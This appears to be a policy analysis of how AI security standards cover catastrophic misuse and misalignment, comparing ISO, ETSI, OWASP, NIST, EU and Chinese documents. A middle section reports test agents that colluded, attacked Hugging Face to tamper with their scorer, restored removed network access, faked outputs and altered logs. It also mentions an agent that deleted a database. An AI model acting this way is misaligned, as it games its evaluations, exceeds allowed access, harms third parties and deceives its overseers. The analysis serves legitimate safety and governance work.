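If they do want a requirement, they already have a way to enforce it. A standard for agents could require a provider to show that it can stop an agent in the middle of a task, even if that keeps the agent from reaching its goal. The CAC could then ask for the results before it registers the service, as it can now ask whether a chatbot incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

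## Whether catastrophic and misalignment threats are crowded out

The table below compares the documents and separates naming a threat from controlling it. "Required" means a company following the document must act on the threat, even if following the document is voluntary. "Advised" means the document recommends a control, and "named" means it only mentions the threat. "Indirect" means some controls would help against the threat although they aren't aimed at it. Few committees publish their accounts, so the funding column mostly reflects who employs the experts.

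| Document | Authors | Main funders | Source of mandate | Outside attackers | Malicious users | Catastrophic misuse | The AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committee | Experts' employers | Committee vote | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | International committee | Experts' employers | Committee vote | Advised | In part | No | No |
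| prEN 18282 (draft) | European committee | Experts' employers | AI Act | Required | In part | No | Probably not |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI, from a UK government code | Member companies, UK taxpayers | ETSI | Required | In part | No | Indirect |
| AI Exchange | Volunteers | Employers, sponsors | Own choice | Advised | Advised | Left to the company | Advised |
| OWASP Top 10 lists for AI | Volunteers, many from vendors | Employers, security vendors | Own charter | Advised | Advised | No | Advised |
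| AI Controls Matrix | Industry alliance | Member companies | Own choice | Required | In part | Planned | Indirect, more planned |
| CoSAI's launch agenda | Industry alliance | Sponsor companies | Own choice | Named | Named | Unclear | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Agency staff and co-authors | US taxpayers | Agency | Advised | Advised | Indirect | No |
| NIST AI 800-1 (unfinished) | Agency staff | US taxpayers | Presidential order | Advised | Advised | Advised | No |
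| EU code of practice | Experts appointed by the Commission | Commission, experts' employers | AI Act | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| GB/T 45654 | Companies, universities, state bodies | Their own budgets | Chinese regulator | Required | Required | No | Indirect |
| TC260's governance framework | State bodies, institutes, companies | Probably the state | Chinese regulator | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |

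Only the EU code requires action against all four threats. Every document with a control aimed at catastrophic misuse came from a government or from people a government had chosen. No alliance or volunteer community has finished a document with such a control, as we would expect if these threats were being crowded out. But GB/T 45654 and the UK code that ETSI adopted also came from governments, and neither has one.

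The last column looks different. OWASP's volunteers, many of them from security vendors, advise controls against misaligned agents, but NIST's draft on catastrophic misuse doesn't. How standards cover catastrophic misuse and how they cover misalignment therefore need separate explanations.

### Counts of risks across AI documents

The best figures on how often official texts mention catastrophic and misalignment threats come from the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. The documents came from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and were scored against a list of 24 AI risks. A document got the top score for a risk only if it described clear measures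 against that risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 (43%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
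| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 (5%) |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 (5%) |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 (11%) |

Security flaws come up almost nine times as often as misalignment. But documents that mention misalignment are slightly more likely to describe measures in detail, and those that mention weapons or mass harm are about twice as likely. The main problem is therefore that most documents don't mention these threats, rather than that they mention them without describing measures.

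These texts concentrate on attacks even though legislators and officials wrote them. Companies lobby both groups, but they don't draft federal bills the way they draft ISO standards. A document can apparently neglect misalignment even with no vendors on the committee. A plausible reason is that misalignment doesn't fit a category regulators already use, such as privacy or system security. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit one.

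Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, did the scoring. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk subdomain*, a page about the same scoring, warns that the model tended to find coverage wherever a text used governance language. Such errors matter little for the 332 documents on security but could considerably change the figure for misalignment. The study also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

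The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), by the same team, covers a larger set of more than 1,000 documents. Most are still American, so the set can't show how ISO, ETSI and OWASP compare. Misalignment isn't among the five least-covered risks, which include concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems.

Gaps are normal even in documents meant to list AI risks. Kobie's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that when MIT first published its repository, none of the assessments behind it covered all 23 risks then on the list, and the most complete covered 70%. A single omission therefore proves little, though the same omission across many documents is more informative.

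Counting named risks can also make protection look weaker than it is. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, George and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 frameworks of safety measures. One linked a system for validating alignment to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, but others listed measures without connecting them to any risk. Searching those lists for the word "misalignment" would miss useful measures such as spending caps.

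### Which explanation fits each gap

The mandate explains the gaps in prEN 18282 and GB/T 45654 fairly well, because someone outside the drafting group decided what each document was for.

The argument that misalignment is out of scope is weaker for ISO/IEC 27090, ETSI's standard and the OWASP AI Exchange, whose authors chose their own scope. The AI Exchange defines security as "preventing unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". An agent that takes data it has no permission to take fits this definition even if no attacker told it to. The narrower reading, in which a person must be behind the harm, comes more from the field's habits than from the definition.

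A division of labour explains the gaps in OWASP's list for language models and in CoSAI's agenda fairly well, but it explains those in prEN 18282 less well, because that standard's companions are unfinished. The OWASP AI Exchange, in its *General controls*, also lists human control among "non-security" compliance matters, although that entry links to the Exchange's own advice on oversight.

Rejection has the least evidence. In these cases, there is no known written proposal on catastrophic risk or misalignment that a committee turned down. The documented removals and demotions concern other subjects, such as fairness at NIST and discrimination in the EU code. The lack of a known rejection is much stronger evidence that none occurred for the EU code, whose drafts are public, and OWASP, where anyone can propose a change, than for ISO and JTC 21, which keep their comment files private.

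The remaining explanation, a lack of advocates, is the most likely reason for the gaps in ISO/IEC 27090 and the Exchange. It also fits the AI Controls Matrix, though the Matrix probably lacked money, which a grant has since supplied. The Matrix is the closest of these cases to crowding out.

### The argument for crowding out

The argument is roughly that companies dominate the groups that write AI security standards, and that they prefer requirements that cost little to meet or help them sell products. The standards would therefore reflect these preferences and leave out severe threats.

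Companies dominate the two alliances and probably OWASP's lists. Whether they dominate JTC 21 depends on how one counts consultants. A state body seems to have led the work on GB/T 45654, and companies did not write the EU code or most of NIST's texts. The premise that companies dominate is true of some documents but too broad for the field as a whole.

The claim about preferences combines two motives that often conflict. Companies that have to follow a standard want it short, while security vendors gain when it has more requirements. On the Exchange's website, Peloton's security chief praises the project for helping to "avoid unnecessary requirements by building in flexible compliance". In OWASP's September announcement, the founder of the vendor WitnessAI welcomed new work on agents, where the question moves "from what a model can say to what a system can do". Vendors have good reason to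 want a standard to cover misaligned agents, because they can sell the sandboxing and monitoring.

A bank saves no money by preventing catastrophic misuse of AI, such as a biological attack, and most vendors sell no product to prevent it. A few firms sell tests for dangerous capabilities, but they depend on rules like the EU code to create demand. The motives to save money and to sell products therefore both draw attention away from catastrophic misuse, while only one of them draws attention away from misalignment.

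Whether texts follow companies' preferences depends a good deal on who sets the mandate. The companies that reportedly backed ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act did not get it adopted, and loss of control stayed in the EU code. Where the law or a regulator fixes the list of threats, companies seem to influence how strict the rules are more than which threats they cover. An alliance or volunteer project has no such list, so its members' daily experience has much more influence on which threats it covers.

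A working group can also leave out a threat that nobody objects to covering. Suppose a group gets 1,000 hours of work a year, all from people whose employers sell or use business software. Each entry takes 50 hours, so the group can write twenty, and its members choose the twenty problems they meet most often. Catastrophic misuse ranks twenty-first, so it is left out, though a grant for 50 more hours of work would get it written. This version of the crowding-out claim fits the Cloud Security Alliance much better than one in which companies block subjects they dislike.

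Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the emphasis on attacks. US legislators and agencies have also focused on them, and NIST's misuse draft leaves out misalignment even though NIST has no products to sell. The professional habits of security specialists probably explain part of the pattern.

### The break-in at Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes a joint investigation with the evaluation group METR, describes about 1,200 agents in separate test environments. The agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely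 seemed to be trying to deceive people.

This was misalignment, and the evidence on motive is good because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning. They could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

To Hugging Face, the agents were outside attackers, and any ordinary security standard would have covered keeping them out. It is harder to say in which documents a developer would have read that its own agents might do this.

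| Document | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Covered loss of control and treated AI models as possible insiders | No known change |
| OWASP's list for agents | Named misalignment, concealment and self-directed action | No known change |
| US government request on agents | Asked about misaligned objectives | Advice on incidents during training and evaluation |
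| TC260's framework | Named loss of control | New version describes a model that broke out of a test |
| Cloud Security Alliance's annex | Announced, with no controls yet | Still no published controls |
| AI Exchange | Uncertain, because the guide changes continually | Added the incident and a related control |
| prEN 18282 | Assumed a malicious third party | No known change |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Focused on deliberate attacks | Published in October with that focus |

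At least four documents had therefore mentioned something like the threat, but even the strictest, the EU code, might not have applied. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The EU code requires the risk assessment only by the time a model is released, so OpenAI could perhaps have complied and still run the evaluation. Most of the other documents are written for companies that build or use AI products, and they offer little guidance on a developer's internal experiments.

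The OWASP list and federal documents also largely overlooked cooperation between agents. The OWASP list has an entry on insecure communication between agents, but its launch announcement describes spoofed messages that mislead a group. In July, the agents' messages were mostly genuine, and the problem was that the agents helped each other. Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention risks from agents interacting, although in late 2025 the 272 experts cited by Hung and colleagues had rated several sectors as highly vulnerable to these risks.

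A formal standard can easily miss such an event. According to IsecT's commentary, the scope of ISO/IEC 27090 excludes cases in which AI systems attack other AI systems. The break-in happened three months before the standard was published, far too late for the committee to reopen the scope. The European draft was in a similar position, since the OWASP AI Exchange described it in October as ready for its final internal review.

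The OWASP AI Exchange could react faster because a volunteer can edit it at any time. In *Runtime conventional security threats*, it now tells companies to check every shared service that an isolated agent can still reach, and to test again after a repair. OpenAI's agents had restored their internet access and message board after the company removed both. The Exchange's advice is useful, and few documents on prompt injection would include it.

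But the Exchange treats the incident as a failure of isolation. The section's stated aim is to contain "a hijacked agent", although nobody had hijacked the agents involved. A company that follows the advice will build a better sandbox but may not investigate why its agent would try to get out.

### Whether misalignment enters standards once it costs companies money

The timing gives this idea some support. OWASP's list for agents appeared after a coding agent deleted a customer's database, and the Exchange and TC260 added material after July. The break-in also created legal trouble for OpenAI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, mentions that 15 state attorneys general had asked for more details and Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

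The idea has two problems. First, the AI Act's recitals, the EU code and the US request on agents all named misalignment earlier, so it can enter official texts before it costs anyone money. Second, an incident supplies evidence as well as costs, so after July a committee could no longer call such behaviour speculative, even if it cared nothing about anyone's legal bills.

Environmental damage is a fairly good case for separating the two explanations, because it costs AI companies little and is easy to measure. Anyone with the right data can estimate a data centre's emissions. Yet only two of the 684 federal documents describe detailed measures against AI's environmental harm. US politics may explain much of that, but the figure suggests that evidence alone isn't enough to get a harm addressed.

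If cost does matter, standards will probably cover misaligned agents that harm their owners or other companies, because those victims, such as Hugging Face, can cancel contracts or sue. Standards may not cover catastrophic misuse until a law requires it or a grant funds it, since a company has little commercial reason to prepare for a disaster it expects never to happen.

### Objections

Some people would object that security standards are the wrong place to address these threats. For catastrophic misuse they are often right, because a model's developer is much better placed to test it than a company that only uses it.

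The objection is much weaker for misaligned agents, since security teams already manage the permissions and network access that limit them. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the run continued. OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if a problem remains unresolved. Any security standard could include a similar rule without taking a position on AI systems' goals.

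Developers can already measure some misalignment, so a requirement to test for it would not be empty, as another objection holds. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. That is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a test in one setup can be misleading about how a model behaves in another.

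Suppose a model tries to break into other systems in 10% of runs in a research setting and in 0.1% of runs in the finished product. An auditor who runs the product 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. The developer's staff, using the same model in the research setting, would see an attempt in about one run in ten. A standard would therefore have to specify the setting as well as the test, and probably require many more runs.

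It would also have to protect the results. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though the examples Greenblatt describes were easy to notice. Agents also changed some activity logs, but the investigators did not see them alter the original records behind the transcripts. Auditors can already check whether an agent can edit the records of its own work, so immature testing is a poor reason to leave misalignment out, at least for containment and record-keeping.

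The last objection, that the people who want these threats covered have interests too, is correct. Some of the main donors to AI safety work have held stakes in Anthropic, and safety organisations get more grants when people take their concerns seriously. The count of federal documents also came partly out of a programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which Hung and colleagues thank for coordinating and supporting the project.

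This is a reason to check their work as we would a vendor's. The federal count holds up reasonably well. It includes its scoring rules and the number of documents behind each percentage, and the risks it lists as neglected include jobs and the environment, which a group promoting fears of rogue AI would have had little reason to emphasise. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, but they depended on the company for the transcripts and accepted its limits on the scope. Their account of the agents' motives is more reliable than OpenAI's word alone would be, but only OpenAI has said publicly whether the safeguards were adequate.
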